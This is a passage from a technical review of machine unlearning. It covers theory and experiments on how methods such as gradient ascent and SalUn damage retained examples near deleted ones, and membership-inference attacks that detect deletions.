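Here *n* is the number of original training examples, and *e* is the retrained model's error on the deleted example. *k*<sub>af</sub> = *x*<sub>a</sub>ᵀ*H*<sup>−1</sup>*x*<sub>f</sub> and *k*<sub>ff</sub> = *x*<sub>f</sub>ᵀ*H*<sup>−1</sup>*x*<sub>f</sub> are inner products weighted by the inverse of a matrix *H*, which measures how strongly the retained data covers each direction of the embedding space. The inverse gives more weight to directions with little retained data.

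Suppose a deleted image of a truck has a common feature, such as wheels, and a rare one, such as a car-like front, and that *H* is 1 in the direction of the wheels and 0.01 in the direction of the front. A retained image that shares only the front will move 100 times as far as one that shares only the wheels to the same degree, even though both could have the same cosine similarity to the deleted image. Training on the retain set protects features that many retained examples share, but gives much less protection to rare ones.

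The denominator makes the difference larger for unusual deleted examples, which have a large *k*<sub>ff</sub>. The difference doubles when (*ρ*/*n*)*k*<sub>ff</sub> is 0.5, is multiplied by 10 at 0.9, and grows without limit as the value approaches 1.

Zhao and colleagues extended the formula to other models by approximation and tested it on a small network for MNIST handwritten digits and on a head trained on frozen CIFAR-10 features. For three methods that combine gradient ascent with training on the retain set, predicted and actual output differences on retained images had correlations of 0.72 to 0.97, though the predicted sizes of the differences were less accurate. The predictions were of no use for gradient ascent without retained data, where the correlations ranged from −0.11 to 0.29.

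The successful tests had favourable conditions because the researchers started from the retrained model and stayed very close to it. An operator has to start from the original model, and Zhao and colleagues found that this can lead to a different solution, for which the formula fails. On a small language model, a version of the score that needs less computation correlated only modestly (0.26 to 0.49) with how much unlearning disturbed each retained example, about as well as simpler measures such as the example's loss.

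### When ascent and descent cancel

If deleted and retained examples are very similar, raising the loss on the deleted ones conflicts with lowering it on the retained ones. *Ascent Fails to Forget* (Mavrothalassitis, Puigdemont and colleagues, 2025) shows this for a form of logistic regression with a penalty on large weights.

In the simplest case, all the examples are alike and the model has one weight *w*. The average loss is exp(−*w*) on any subset of the data, and the penalty adds (*λ*/2)*w*². Deleting some examples doesn't change this average, so the original model already matches the retrained one, with a weight of about 1.75 when *λ* is 0.1. If unlearning minimises the average retain loss minus the average forget loss, plus the penalty, the two losses cancel and only the penalty remains. The weight then falls to zero, and the model can no longer classify any of the examples.

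A smaller weight on the forget loss would cancel less of the retain loss. But Mavrothalassitis and colleagues prove that with equal weights, over a range of overlaps, the unlearned and retrained solutions lie on opposite sides of the original model. Every step towards the unlearned solution then moves the model away from the retrained one, so stopping early doesn't help and the operator would do better not to change the model.

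They also construct a case that fine-tuning can't always repair. It has 14 training points in four groups, one of them made up of four identical positive points. The original model classifies 13 of the 14 correctly. Someone then asks to delete two of the four identical points. A model retrained without them keeps the same boundary and classifies 11 of the remaining 12 correctly. With ascent, the two deleted copies cancel the two retained ones, as if all four had been deleted. The best boundary for this distorted problem misclassifies both retained copies, leaving 10 of 12 points correct. This boundary is at a local minimum of the loss, where later fine-tuning on the retain set can get stuck.

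*Why Some Models Resist Unlearning* (Chang and Khanna, 2026) treats the same conflict more generally through what it calls coherence. The paper approximates each example's loss near the trained weights by a quadratic bowl and assumes that its gradient is zero at the bottom. After a small change in the weights, the gradient depends only on the bowl's curvature, so examples with aligned curvature also have aligned gradients.

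When coherence between the retain and forget sets is high, gradient descent on the retain set and gradient ascent on the forget set push the model's parameters in opposite directions. Either the two updates cancel and the model barely changes, or ascent is stronger and performance on the retain set falls too. When coherence is low, the parameters can move in some directions that change performance on the forget set with little effect on the retain set.

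Chang and Khanna's two main theorems give conditions under which the weights leave the original minimum or return to it. Higher coherence makes it harder for the weights to leave. Neither theorem compares the result with a retrained model, so the link between coherence and harm is plausible but unproved.

Adding more noise to CIFAR-10 images makes a network memorise more peculiarities of individual images, which should lower coherence. In an experiment with these noisy images, the average loss on the deleted images after 250 unlearning steps was 0.18 with the least noise and 1.14 with the most. As expected, memorised examples were easier to push away, but the higher loss could reflect either correct forgetting or over-forgetting.

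Chang and Khanna also argue that random labels help by making the forget set's gradients almost unrelated to the retained examples' curvature. This doesn't hold for a linear classifier. Relabelling a deleted truck changes the size and sign of the update for each class, but the update still lies along the truck's embedding. The curvature of the cross-entropy loss doesn't depend on the label. Random labels may still help the weights leave the original minimum, but by Dolgova and Stich's argument they would also damage the model's predictions on similar examples.

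### What changes in deep networks

The propositions assume fixed features, but most unlearning methods also update the backbone. For a small step in a deep network, the relevant similarity is the inner product between the gradients of two examples' outputs with respect to all the weights. That similarity changes as the weights do, so examples that were dissimilar at the start of unlearning may be affected later.

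Unlearning can also move the embeddings of retained examples. *Sharpness-Aware Machine Unlearning* (Tang and Khanna, 2025) includes plots in which unlearning with ordinary gradient steps pushed the deleted examples away and scattered retained examples of the same class. The scattering was milder with sharpness-aware minimisation, which favours weights whose loss stays low when they change slightly. The plots are consistent with the theory that damage spreads within a class, but they don't measure how the damage depends on similarity.

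Interpolation is also a problem, because Propositions 3.2 and 3.3 need at least as many dimensions as training examples. A ResNet-18 embedding has 512 dimensions and CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images, so the propositions can't apply literally to a head on fixed ResNet-18 embeddings. They fit better if each example's features are its gradients with respect to the network's millions of weights, but those gradients stay approximately fixed only for small changes to the weights.

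Because the theory keeps the features fixed, its retrained model is a new head on old features that already reflect the deleted examples. Dolgova and Stich deleted half of one CIFAR-100 class, then trained a small network on the original model's frozen embeddings of nearby retained images. This network classified 98.5% of the deleted images correctly without having trained on them, compared with 47.4% for a fully retrained model. A theory based on the old embeddings could therefore set the target for accuracy on deleted examples far too high.

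Training on similar examples can also change the model's loss on the forgotten ones. Cheng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Machine Unlearning under Retain-Forget Entanglement*, divide the retain set into adjacent examples, which are closely related to the forget set, and remote ones. If the forget set is one kind of image within a broader class, the adjacent examples are the rest of that class. They first raised the loss on the forget set while protecting performance on the remote examples, which reduced performance on the adjacent ones. They then restored performance on the adjacent examples, removing from each update the part that would change the average loss on the forget set.

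The average loss on the deleted examples stayed stable, but accuracy on them rose steadily. Repairing the adjacent examples lowered the loss on deleted examples that resembled them, and a rise in loss on less similar deleted examples offset the decrease. Cheng and colleagues count the recovered accuracy as a failure because they want the model to perform badly on the forget set. If the goal is instead to match a retrained model, some of that recovery may be correct. The rise in loss on the less similar examples is a larger concern because this repair could worsen their over-forgetting.

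## Experiments measuring damage to examples that were not deleted

If damage spreads through shared features, it should be greatest for the retained examples most similar to the deleted ones. These close neighbours make up a small part of the retain set, so an average over the whole set would barely show the damage. Dolgova and Stich therefore examined the neighbours separately, comparing each unlearned model with a retrained one.

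### Digits that resemble a deleted class

Their first test used MNIST. They made a network unlearn every 9, using either 120 steps of gradient ascent or 300 steps of random labelling on the nines alone, and repeated each test ten times. For each remaining digit, they compared how much accuracy fell relative to retraining with how close that digit's images were to the nines in embedding space. With both methods, the digits closest to the nines in that space tended to lose the most accuracy.

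The lost accuracy must come from changes to the other outputs or to the embeddings, because stopping the model from predicting "9" can't by itself make it misclassify a 4 that it used to classify correctly.

The test compares only nine retained classes, and they differ in more than their distance from the forgotten nines. A digit that is hard to recognise already has many images near a decision boundary, where a small change is enough to cause an error. Neither method trained on any retained digits, so the loss did not penalise errors on them.

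### Half of the couches

The second test is closer to a real deletion request. Dolgova and Stich deleted 250 of the 500 training images in CIFAR-100's "couch" class and averaged the results over five runs with ResNet-56. The retrained model classified 99.7% of the retained couches correctly but only 47.4% of the deleted ones. To match it, an unlearning method has to produce very different accuracies on two groups of very similar images.

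Influence unlearning, one of the methods tested, uses the curvature of the loss to estimate how leaving the deleted examples out of training would have changed the weights, then applies a scaled version of that change. The table gives accuracy in percent, with the difference from retraining in brackets.

| Method | All retained images | Retained couches | Deleted couches | Test couches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
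| Retraining | 99.9 | 99.7 | 47.4 | 49.6 |
| Gradient ascent | 98.6 (−1.3) | 66.6 (−33.1) | 68.6 (+21.2) | 31.0 (−18.6) |
| Influence unlearning | 99.6 (−0.3) | 74.6 (−25.0) | 70.6 (+23.2) | 32.0 (−17.6) |
| SalUn | 94.3 (−5.6) | 81.2 (−18.5) | 67.2 (+19.8) | 43.0 (−6.6) |
| Random labelling | 94.6 (−5.3) | 88.2 (−11.4) | 73.2 (+25.8) | 50.2 (+0.6) |
| Fine-tuning | 94.1 (−5.8) | 95.2 (−4.5) | 79.0 (+31.6) | 58.6 (+9.0) |

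Gradient ascent lowered accuracy by 1.3 points over the whole retain set but by 33.1 points on the retained couches. These couches are only 0.5% of the retain set, so a model could misclassify every one of them and lose just half a point overall. They account for about 80 of the roughly 650 extra errors that gradient ascent made on retained images. That proportion is 25 times their share of the retain set, but most of the extra errors were in other classes.

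Fine-tuning is a useful control because it trains only on the retain set. It lost 5.8 points overall, about as much as SalUn and random labelling, but slightly less than 5.8 points on the retained couches. The general loss of five or six points therefore probably comes from the extra training. The additional loss on couches appears only with SalUn and random labelling, so the wrong labels are its likely cause.

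The results on test couches are harder to interpret. Fine-tuning and random labelling scored above the retrained model, presumably because they kept some of what the original model had learned from the deleted couches. This under-forgetting can hide damage to accuracy on test couches. The sample is also small, since CIFAR-100 has only 100 test images of couches.

Dolgova and Stich then grouped all retained and test images into bins by the cosine similarity between each image's embedding in the original model and the average embedding of the deleted couches. They compared accuracy and confidence in each bin with the retrained model's. The existing methods fell furthest below the retrained model in the bins most similar to the deleted couches, for both retained and test images.

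This neighbourhood includes more than couches. About 1,000 retained images had a similarity above roughly 0.75, and at most 250 of them can be couches. But the bins with the highest similarity probably contain mainly couches, so the plots don't separate the effect of similarity from the effect of sharing a label.

### Damage without over-forgetting

Gradient ascent, influence unlearning, SalUn and random labelling all left accuracy on the deleted couches about 20 points or more above retraining. Measured by accuracy, these methods under-forgot those couches but still damaged the retained ones, so damage to nearby examples does not require over-forgetting.

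The membership attack, however, suggests that SalUn and random labelling made the model less confident on the deleted couches. It labelled 84.0% of them as non-training data after SalUn and 84.9% after random labelling, compared with 71.3% after retraining, although the first two figures varied widely between runs. The figures were 65.7% for gradient ascent and 69.1% for influence unlearning. These two methods did not over-forget on either measure, and they did the most damage to the retained couches. Individual couches may still have been over-forgotten, since both measures describe the whole group.

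Retraining barely changes predictions on the retained couches, so any large drop in accuracy there is damage. It greatly lowers accuracy on the deleted couches. After gradient ascent, accuracy was 66.6% on the retained couches, much lower than after retraining, and 68.6% on the deleted couches, higher than after retraining.

Over-forgetting and damage are easier to distinguish when the same test is run on five more classes. The table shows results for gradient ascent when half of each class is deleted. The first two columns are percentages, and the last two are differences from retraining in percentage points.

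| Class | Deleted images, retrained | Deleted images, gradient ascent | Difference on deleted images | Difference on retained images of the class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Couch | 47.4 | 68.6 | +21.2 | −33.1 |
| Shark | 54.9 | 62.9 | +7.9 | −43.2 |
| Oak tree | 61.1 | 65.0 | +4.0 | −34.5 |
| Hamster | 72.7 | 65.1 | −7.5 | −30.7 |
| Apple | 79.3 | 67.4 | −12.0 | −28.7 |
| Road | 86.1 | 66.3 | −19.8 | −27.8 |

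Gradient ascent under-forgot couches and over-forgot roads, but it damaged the retained images of both classes. Roads, the most over-forgotten class, had the least damage of the six classes.

The way Dolgova and Stich chose each method's settings probably explains why the damage is so similar across classes. They took the settings that gave the lowest accuracy on the deleted images, among those that kept accuracy above 70% on the retained images of the class and above 90% on the whole retain set. They did not use the retrained model to choose. A method that lowers accuracy equally on the deleted and retained images of the class would end up near 70% on both, and gradient ascent roughly did. The rule therefore partly explains the loss of about 30 points, and a gentler run would have done less damage and forgotten less. It can't be the whole explanation, because several results, including the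 one for couches, are below the 70% limit.

The small gap between the groups is stronger evidence. In all six classes, the retained and deleted images were within about 6 points of each other after gradient ascent, but 14 to 52 points apart after retraining.

Other methods were less consistent. Random labelling lost no more accuracy on retained apples than on the retain set as a whole, and only slightly more on retained roads. Influence unlearning barely changed accuracy on apples, hamsters and roads, even for the deleted images, but it reduced accuracy on retained oak trees to zero.

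The results for the six classes are better evidence of a general effect than the five runs on couches. Accuracy on test couches after gradient ascent was the same in all five runs, so those runs probably shared one original model and one forget set.

Larger deletions made the local damage worse. When Dolgova and Stich deleted 90% of the couches, influence unlearning was one of the best methods in the test by average gap, which combines the four usual scores. It came within 2.9 points of retraining on that measure, but it classified only 17.6% of the 50 remaining couches correctly, compared with 98.8% for the retrained model.

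SalUn was used to make a small vision transformer forget 90% of the nines in SVHN, a dataset of house numbers. The resulting model classified 99.5% of all retained images correctly but only 30.7% of the remaining nines, compared with 100% for a retrained model. On the deleted nines, the SalUn model's accuracy was 31.5%, about 20 points below the retrained model's. Over-forgetting and damage to the remaining nines occurred together, and SalUn again failed to separate the deleted examples from the remaining ones.

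### Retained images near a forgotten class

When a model forgets a whole class, the retained images closest to that class belong to other classes. *Unlearning's Blind Spots* removed one randomly chosen CIFAR-10 class from ResNet-18 and used the average embedding of its images in the original model as its centre. The paper ranked the 9,000 test images of the other classes by distance from that centre and measured accuracy on the nearest ones. The table shows accuracy in percent for methods that did not use retained data.

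| Model | All retained classes | Nearest 10% | Nearest 2% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 93.98 | 77.56 | 57.78 |
| Retrained | 94.71 | 84.11 | 81.11 |
| Random labelling | 91.41 | 71.33 | 61.67 |
| SalUn | 89.09 | 73.22 | 63.89 |
| Gradient ascent | 81.37 | 54.89 | 37.78 |

SalUn was 5.6 points below retraining on all the retained classes and 17.2 points below on the nearest 2%. For random labelling the two gaps were 3.3 and 19.4 points, and for gradient ascent they were 13.3 and 43.3.

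The original model did badly on the nearest images partly because of how the researchers selected them. The model is likely to mistake an automobile for a truck if the image's embedding lies close to the truck centre. When "truck" is no longer a possible answer, many of these images will get the right label, which helps to explain why retraining raised accuracy from 57.78% to 81.11%. SalUn's accuracy of 63.89% is higher than the original model's but far below the retrained model's, so comparing the model only before and after unlearning would not have revealed the damage.

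The nearest 2% contains only 180 images, so the difference in accuracy between SalUn and random labelling amounts to four images. The paper describes its results as averages over three runs, but every accuracy for the nearest 2% corresponds to a whole number of images out of 180. This would be unlikely for averages, so the figures may come from a single run.

This design can locate damage but can't connect it to over-forgetting, which the probability test can't detect when a whole class is deleted.

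### A score that needs no retained data

An operator without the retain set can't look up the nearest retained images. *Unlearning's Blind Spots* proposes a score called OU@ε for this situation, where OU stands for "over-unlearning". It uses only the deleted images, the original model and the unlearned model:

1. Alter each deleted image slightly, changing no pixel value by more than *ε*, which is 0.03 in the main experiments. The alteration takes three small steps that raise the original model's loss, which pushes the image towards the boundary with another class. These altered images stand in for retained images near the boundary.
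2. Run the altered image through the original model. Set the probability of every forgotten class to zero and rescale the other probabilities so that they sum to 1. The paper calls this a masked softmax.
3. Run the same image through the unlearned model and calculate how far its probabilities diverge from the masked ones.
4. Average the divergence over all the altered images.

If *m*(*x*′) is the original model's masked output for an altered image *x*′ and *q*(*x*′) is the unlearned model's output, then

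OU@ε = average over *x*′ of *D*(*m*(*x*′), *q*(*x*′))

In the experiments, *D* is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which measures how far each of two distributions lies from their average. With natural logarithms, it is 0 for identical distributions and about 0.69 for distributions with no overlap. A higher OU@ε is supposed to mean more damage.

Suppose the original model gives an altered truck image probabilities of 0.60 for "truck", 0.30 for "automobile" and 0.10 for "ship". Masking removes "truck" and rescales the others to 0.75 for "automobile" and 0.25 for "ship". An unlearned model with exactly those probabilities scores 0, and one that gives "frog" a probability of 1 scores 0.69. A model retrained without trucks might give 0.95 to "automobile" and 0.05 to "ship". It would score 0.04, even though its answer is correct by the standard of retraining.

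The same problem appears in the results. On CIFAR-10, the retrained model scored 0.2384, worse than SalUn's 0.1664 and random labelling's 0.1561, even though it was far more accurate than either on the images nearest to the forgotten class. OU@ε measures drift from the original model, and retraining also causes drift. The original model with its "truck" output switched off would score exactly zero, even though its backbone would still contain everything it had learned from the trucks.

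Some of the retrained model's score may come from ordinary variation between training runs rather than from the deletion. The alterations are also designed to mislead the original model, so a separately trained network may respond to them differently. A second model trained on all the data from a different random initialization would show how large these effects are, but the paper doesn't include one.

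The score is more useful for comparing unlearned models. Across the ten unlearned models in the paper's CIFAR-10 test, a lower OU@ε generally went with higher accuracy on the nearest 2% of images, with a rank correlation of about 0.77. Adding the retrained model reduces the correlation to about 0.50. The paper's comparison of the two measures leaves out the retrained model's score. Replacing the targeted alterations with random noise changed the scores only moderately.

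*Unlearning's Blind Spots* explicitly rejects retraining as its standard. It aims to stop a model from recognising a class or quickly relearning it, while preserving the rest of the original model's knowledge. OU@ε is a reasonable measure of how well the model keeps the rest of that knowledge, but it can't show that an unlearned model has damaged predictions that retraining would have preserved.

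### Collapse without retained data

Damage can spread beyond examples close to the deleted ones. When SalUn removed ten CIFAR-100 classes without using retained data, accuracy on the retained training images fell from 99.98% to 22.89%. In the same test, accuracy was 23.58% after random labelling and 16.37% after gradient ascent. After SalUn removed a single CIFAR-10 class, accuracy on the retained training images was 98.18%.

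These figures overstate how much damage the methods must do. *Decoupled Distillation to Erase* (Zhou, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) also removed ten CIFAR-100 classes from ResNet-18 without retained data. The table compares test accuracy (%) in the two studies.

| Method | *Blind Spots*: forgotten classes | *Blind Spots*: retained classes | Zhou and colleagues: forgotten classes | Zhou and colleagues: retained classes |
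|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retraining | 0.00 | 76.31 | 0.00 | 79.08 |
| Random labelling | 3.60 | 17.94 | 3.10 | 59.97 |
| SalUn | 3.70 | 17.27 | 3.20 | 53.84 |
| Gradient ascent | 5.60 | 12.62 | 2.10 | 67.11 |

The methods forgot at least as much in the second study and did far less damage, so forgetting ten classes doesn't have to cause the collapse. The most likely explanation is a difference in tuning, because Zhou and colleagues searched for the best learning rate for each method. The two studies may also have removed different classes.

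Even with that tuning, SalUn scored 25 points lower on the retained classes than retraining did. Much of this damage probably comes from the lack of retained data. Zhou and colleagues used SalUn to delete one class, with and without its usual training on the retain set. Without that training, test accuracy on the retained classes was 70.18% instead of 93.91% on CIFAR-10, and 59.73% instead of 74.27% on CIFAR-100.

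Removing more classes did not always cause more damage. When SalUn was run without retained data, accuracy on the retained CIFAR-100 classes was 53.84% after removing ten classes but 62.31% after removing twenty. Judging a method from one forget set is therefore risky.

Training on retained data can limit the damage from unlearning, and so can the choice of targets for the deleted images. Zhou and colleagues' method trains on the deleted images with the original model's masked probabilities as targets. After ten deletions, it kept 77.61% accuracy on the retained classes, compared with 59.97% for random labelling on the same images.

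### Unfamiliar images

A classifier may also need to recognise when an image belongs to none of its classes, and accuracy doesn't measure this. Peng, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Break the Boundary*, used gradient ascent to remove ten CIFAR-100 classes from a ResNet-34, then tested it on five unrelated image datasets. At a threshold that accepts 95% of familiar images, the model wrongly accepted 54.3% of the unfamiliar ones on average, up from 41.0% before unlearning. Accuracy on the retained classes fell by less than a percentage point.

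This comparison is with the original model. Peng and colleagues also trained a model from scratch on the retained classes, but only for as many passes over the data as the unlearning methods had. It reached 40.1% accuracy on those classes, so it isn't a valid reference. A fully retrained model might also have been worse than the original at detecting unfamiliar images.

### Related knowledge in language models

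Researchers have measured a similar pattern in language models, but the task there is usually to remove a dangerous subject, not particular training examples. *RippleBench* (2025) tests a Llama 3 model on questions at increasing distances from an unlearned area of biology. Accuracy dropped sharply near that area with every unlearning method, and recovered farther away with nearly all of them. *Orthogonal Boundary Unlearning for Dual-Use Concepts in Large Language Models* (Ronchetti, 2026) calls the loss of harmless knowledge close to hazardous knowledge "concept bleeding" and lists three other benchmarks for cases where the two overlap. *RippleBench* compares accuracy with that of the model before unlearning. A model trained without the dangerous material might also do worse on neighbouring subjects, so the drop can't be counted as collateral damage in the sense used for image classifiers.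 Some of the drop may also be intended, since knowledge close to a dangerous subject can itself be dangerous.

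## Attack studies: privacy leaks and harmful deletion requests

Over-forgetting can harm the person who asked for the deletion as well as the model. If an unlearned model is much less confident about a deleted photograph than about similar photographs it was never trained on, the low confidence suggests that the photograph was once in the training data and that someone had it removed. Researchers call this the Streisand effect, after Barbra Streisand, whose lawsuit over a photograph of her house made the photograph famous. Liu, Zhang and colleagues attribute the effect to large differences between the unlearned and retrained models (*Breaking the Trilemma of Privacy, Utility, and Efficiency via Controllable Machine Unlearning*, 2023).

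Such a leak can matter even if the attacker never sees the deleted record. *When Machine Unlearning Jeopardizes Privacy* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a model trained on the clinical records of people with a certain disease. Anyone who discovers that a patient's record was in the training data also learns the diagnosis.

### How low confidence reveals a deletion

Over-forgetting can reveal that an image was unlearned, even though the membership attacks used in standard evaluations label the image as non-training data and so make the deletion look successful. An attacker who knows that the operator unlearns data can test whether the model unlearned an image or never saw it. Unusually low confidence on the image is as useful for this test as unusually high confidence.

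Some methods aim for behaviour that could reveal a deletion. *Label Smoothing Improves Machine Unlearning* (Di, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) measures the privacy of a deleted example's label with a number *ε*. At *ε* = 0, which the paper describes as the goal of unlearning, the model's prediction doesn't depend on the true label, so nobody can infer the label from it. But a model retrained without a random set of truck photographs still recognises most of them, so a clear photograph of a truck that an unlearned model classifies no better than chance stands out as possibly deleted.

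### An attack tailored to each example

Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2024), in *Inexact Unlearning Needs More Careful Evaluations*, built an attack called U-LiRA that makes a separate judgement for each image:

1. Train many models on data that includes the image, then make each of them unlearn it.
2. Train many other models without the image.
3. Record the probability *p* that each model gives to the image's true class, and convert it to *v* = log(*p*/(1 − *p*)).
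4. Fit a bell curve to the values from each group, and see which curve better fits the value from the model under attack.

If *f*<sub>u</sub> is the curve for models that unlearned the image and *f*<sub>n</sub> is the curve for models that never saw it, the attack estimates the probability of a deletion as

*f*<sub>u</sub>(*v*) / (*f*<sub>u</sub>(*v*) + *f*<sub>n</sub>(*v*))

Suppose that *v* for a clear truck photograph averages 2 (a probability of 0.88) in models that never saw it and 0 (0.50) in models that unlearned it, with a standard deviation of 0.5 in both groups. If the attacked model gives the photograph a probability of 0.55, *v* is 0.2 and the estimated probability that the photograph was deleted is 0.998. An attack with one threshold for all images would probably miss this deletion, because many harder photographs get 0.55 from models that never saw them.

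Hayes and colleagues trained 256 ResNet-18 models on random halves of CIFAR-10 and made each one unlearn 200 dog images, repeating this with 40 different selections. Before unlearning, both U-LiRA and a conventional attack were right more than 78% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The two best unlearning methods were SCRUB and fine-tuning with a penalty that drives many weights to zero. After unlearning with these methods, the conventional attack's accuracy fell below 55%, but U-LiRA's advantage over guessing was two to three times the conventional attack's. With every method, some deleted images became easier to identify than before unlearning.

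These results show that the unlearned models differ from models that never saw the images. They don't show whether the unlearned models forgot the images too little or too much, because U-LiRA can detect either just as easily.

The clearest sign of over-forgetting came from a language model, PaLM 2. Hayes and colleagues fine-tuned it on 1,000 ordinary examples and 300 that they later unlearned, including 100 random strings of characters. U-LiRA's accuracy on the random strings was lowest after two passes of unlearning, then rose back to its level before unlearning by the tenth pass. Hayes and colleagues explain that the model had changed so much that the strings became identifiable again, for example through extremely large losses.

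Part of the difference may come from extra training that the comparison models did not get. Hayes and colleagues define the method used in this test as fine-tuning, which trains only on the retain set, so the cause may not be a direct push against the strings.

In another experiment, they tried to stop unlearning each string at the right point. They dropped a string from the updates once its probability under the model fell below its average probability under models that had never seen it. The probabilities of many dropped strings kept falling, probably because unlearning the other strings was raising the model's loss on any random string. U-LiRA was still right more than 75% of the time. Stopping separately for each example is therefore not enough if updates for one example also affect the others.

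U-LiRA is a worst-case test. The attacker knows the training recipe and the unlearning method, has similar data, and in the CIFAR-10 experiment could use 128 models of each kind for every image. A successful attack shows that the model's outputs contain evidence of the deletion, but an ordinary user may have no practical way to extract it. A better attack might still succeed where U-LiRA fails. Hayes and colleagues show that a bell curve can fit the outputs of unlearned models poorly, which makes U-LiRA weaker than it could be.

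### Attackers with less information

Tang, Joshi and Kundu (2025), in *Apollo*, tested attackers who can query only the unlearned model. They trained ResNet-18 on 20,000 CIFAR-10 images, deleted a random 10%, and tried to tell 200 deleted images from 200 test images. They compared three attacks:

- a conventional classifier trained on the model's output probabilities for some deleted images and some test images;
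- U-LiRA;
- their own attack, Apollo, which sees only the predicted label.

Apollo makes small changes to an image until it finds a version that should get one label from models that have unlearned the image and a different label from models that never saw it. It then checks which label the model under attack gives to that version.

The table shows the percentage of deleted images that each attack identified. The false positive rate is the percentage of test images that the attack wrongly identified as deleted. Bad Teacher is an unlearning method that trains the model to imitate an incompetent network on the deleted images and a competent one on the retained images.

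| Method | False positive rate | Conventional classifier | U-LiRA | Apollo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retraining | 4.5 | 5.5 | 4.0 | 5.0 |
| Gradient ascent | 6.0 | 16.5 | 68.5 | 18.0 |
| Fine-tuning | 9.5 | 11.5 | 6.5 | 6.5 |
| Bad Teacher | 2.5 | 95.0 | 28.0 | 4.0 |
| SCRUB | 4.0 | 9.0 | 6.0 | 21.5 |
| SalUn | 4.5 | 15.5 | 20.0 | 4.5 |

An attack that guessed at random would identify deleted images at a rate equal to its false positive rate. All three attacks come close to that rate on the retrained model, as expected. The false positive rate differs between rows, so the table doesn't rank the unlearning methods precisely.

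Bad Teacher can expose the images it is meant to make a model forget, an example of the Streisand effect. A conventional classifier found 95% of the deleted images, probably because the model had learned to give them the uninformative predictions of an incompetent network. The effect was weaker on CIFAR-100, where the classifier found 48.5% of the deleted images at a false positive rate of 13.5%. Liu and colleagues credit their warning about the Streisand effect to the paper that introduced Bad Teacher.

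U-LiRA's 68.5% against gradient ascent could come from under-forgetting, over-forgetting or both. Tang and colleagues looked for signs of each in the altered images. With Bad Teacher and SalUn, they found widespread signs of over-forgetting but few of under-forgetting. That fits SalUn's low confidence in other experiments, but the evidence is weak because Apollo did little better than guessing against either method on CIFAR-10.

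Apollo's failure there also suggests that the leak was mainly in the model's confidence, so an operator who published only labels would have blocked most of it. That wouldn't work for SCRUB, because Apollo was the strongest of the three attacks against it.

Tang and colleagues also calculate how close to a deleted image an over-forgotten version can lie. Let *m* be the original model's margin on the image, which is the probability of the true class minus the highest probability of any other class. Suppose that the margin changes by at most *L*<sub>x</sub> per unit of change in the image and at most *L*<sub>θ</sub> per unit of change in the weights, and that unlearning moves the weights by a distance Δ. The unlearned model must then keep the correct label for every version closer to the image than

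(*m* − *L*<sub>θ</sub>Δ) / *L*<sub>x</sub>

With *m* = 0.9, *L*<sub>θ</sub>Δ = 0.5 and *L*<sub>x</sub> = 0.1, this distance is 4. If stronger updates raise *L*<sub>θ</sub>Δ to 0.8, the distance shrinks to 1, so the model may mislabel images that are much more similar to the deleted one. Tang and colleagues present a similar formula as an upper limit on the distance, but their proof shows only that a retrained model is certain to keep the label within the distance it gives. The retrained model may also keep the label farther away, so the proof doesn't establish an upper limit.

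The tests also make the attacker's task easier than usual, because half of the candidate images really were deleted. If an attacker instead checked 10,000 photographs, 100 of which had been deleted from a model using SalUn, the attack would correctly flag 20 of the deleted ones and wrongly flag about 445 others, at U-LiRA's rates in the table. An attacker who already suspects that a particular person's photograph was deleted starts with better odds, and a small increase in certainty may harm that person.

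### Leaks that also follow retraining

An attacker who saved a model's outputs before a deletion can compare them with its outputs afterwards. Chen and colleagues published the first study of this kind of attack in 2020. One measure of an attack's success is AUC, the probability that the attack ranks a random deleted example above a random example that the model never used. On a decision tree, a simple model that classifies an input through a series of tests, a conventional membership attack had an AUC close to 0.5, little better than guessing. Comparing the two sets of outputs raised the AUC to 0.89.

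This leak was not due to over-forgetting. Chen and colleagues produced their unlearned models by retraining from scratch or with SISA, which splits the data among several smaller models and retrains only the one that used the deleted example. Even correct forgetting can lower a model's confidence in an example, and the attacker can see the drop. Publishing only the predicted label prevented the attack, but publishing only the highest probability did not.

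Over-forgetting could make the drop larger and easier to notice. *Learn What You Want to Unlearn* (2024) studies attacks that infer the class of deleted examples and finds that approximate unlearning generally leaks more about that class than exact unlearning. But collateral damage can also hide some of this information. When approximate unlearning removed only five examples of a class, confidence also fell sharply in unrelated classes, which made the deleted class harder to identify.

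*Revisiting Privacy Leakage in Machine Unlearning* (Fu, Naderloui and colleagues, 2026) extended the comparison to people who hadn't asked for a deletion. Its attack sorts examples into deleted, retained and never used, based on the probability of the true class before and after unlearning. The table shows results for ResNet-18, in percent. The first two columns give the share of examples sorted correctly (guessing would give about 33%). The last two give the share of retained CIFAR-100 images that a conventional attack recognised as training data.

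| Method | Sorted correctly, CIFAR-100 | Sorted correctly, TinyImageNet | Retained images recognised before | Retained images recognised after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retraining | 79.98 | 92.50 | 82.00 | 92.65 |
| SISA | 82.33 | 95.60 | 63.25 | 74.41 |
| Fine-tuning with sparsity | 79.96 | 92.83 | 82.53 | 91.07 |
| SCRUB | 73.58 | 89.31 | 81.27 | 86.93 |
| Gradient ascent | 74.89 | 82.92 | 82.43 | 88.40 |

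The retained images also became more exposed after exact retraining, and by more than after SCRUB or gradient ascent. Over-forgetting can't explain this increase. Fu and colleagues suggest that training fits the retained images more closely once the deleted ones are gone. They also found that sorting was generally easier after exact unlearning, because approximate methods under-forgot some deleted examples, which still looked like retained ones and so were partly protected from this attack.

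The size of the increase is uncertain because another table in the same paper lists the figure after retraining as 90.65% instead of 92.65%. The measure also does not count false alarms, so it would rise if the attack labelled more images of every kind as training data.

Hayes and colleagues found a similar problem for individual images. After NegGrad+, U-LiRA's confidence that an image was in the training data rose for nearly 70% of the retained dog images. They think the extra training on retained data is a likely cause, since it can make a model overfit that data.

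Training with differential privacy, which limits each example's effect on the model and adds noise to it, nearly defeated Fu and colleagues' attack. For a small network trained on CIFAR-10, the share of examples the attack sorted correctly fell from 62.87% to 34.60%. But the model's test accuracy also fell, from 68.03% to 49.77%.

### Harmful deletion requests

A user can also misuse unlearning to damage a model. *A Duty to Forget, a Right to be Assured?* considers a company that runs a classifier as an online service and doesn't keep the training data. Users who want their data removed have to upload it again, and the service unlearns whatever they send. A malicious user can therefore submit altered data that makes the model worse at recognising a class the user never contributed to. The user only needs to be able to query the model and doesn't need access to its weights.

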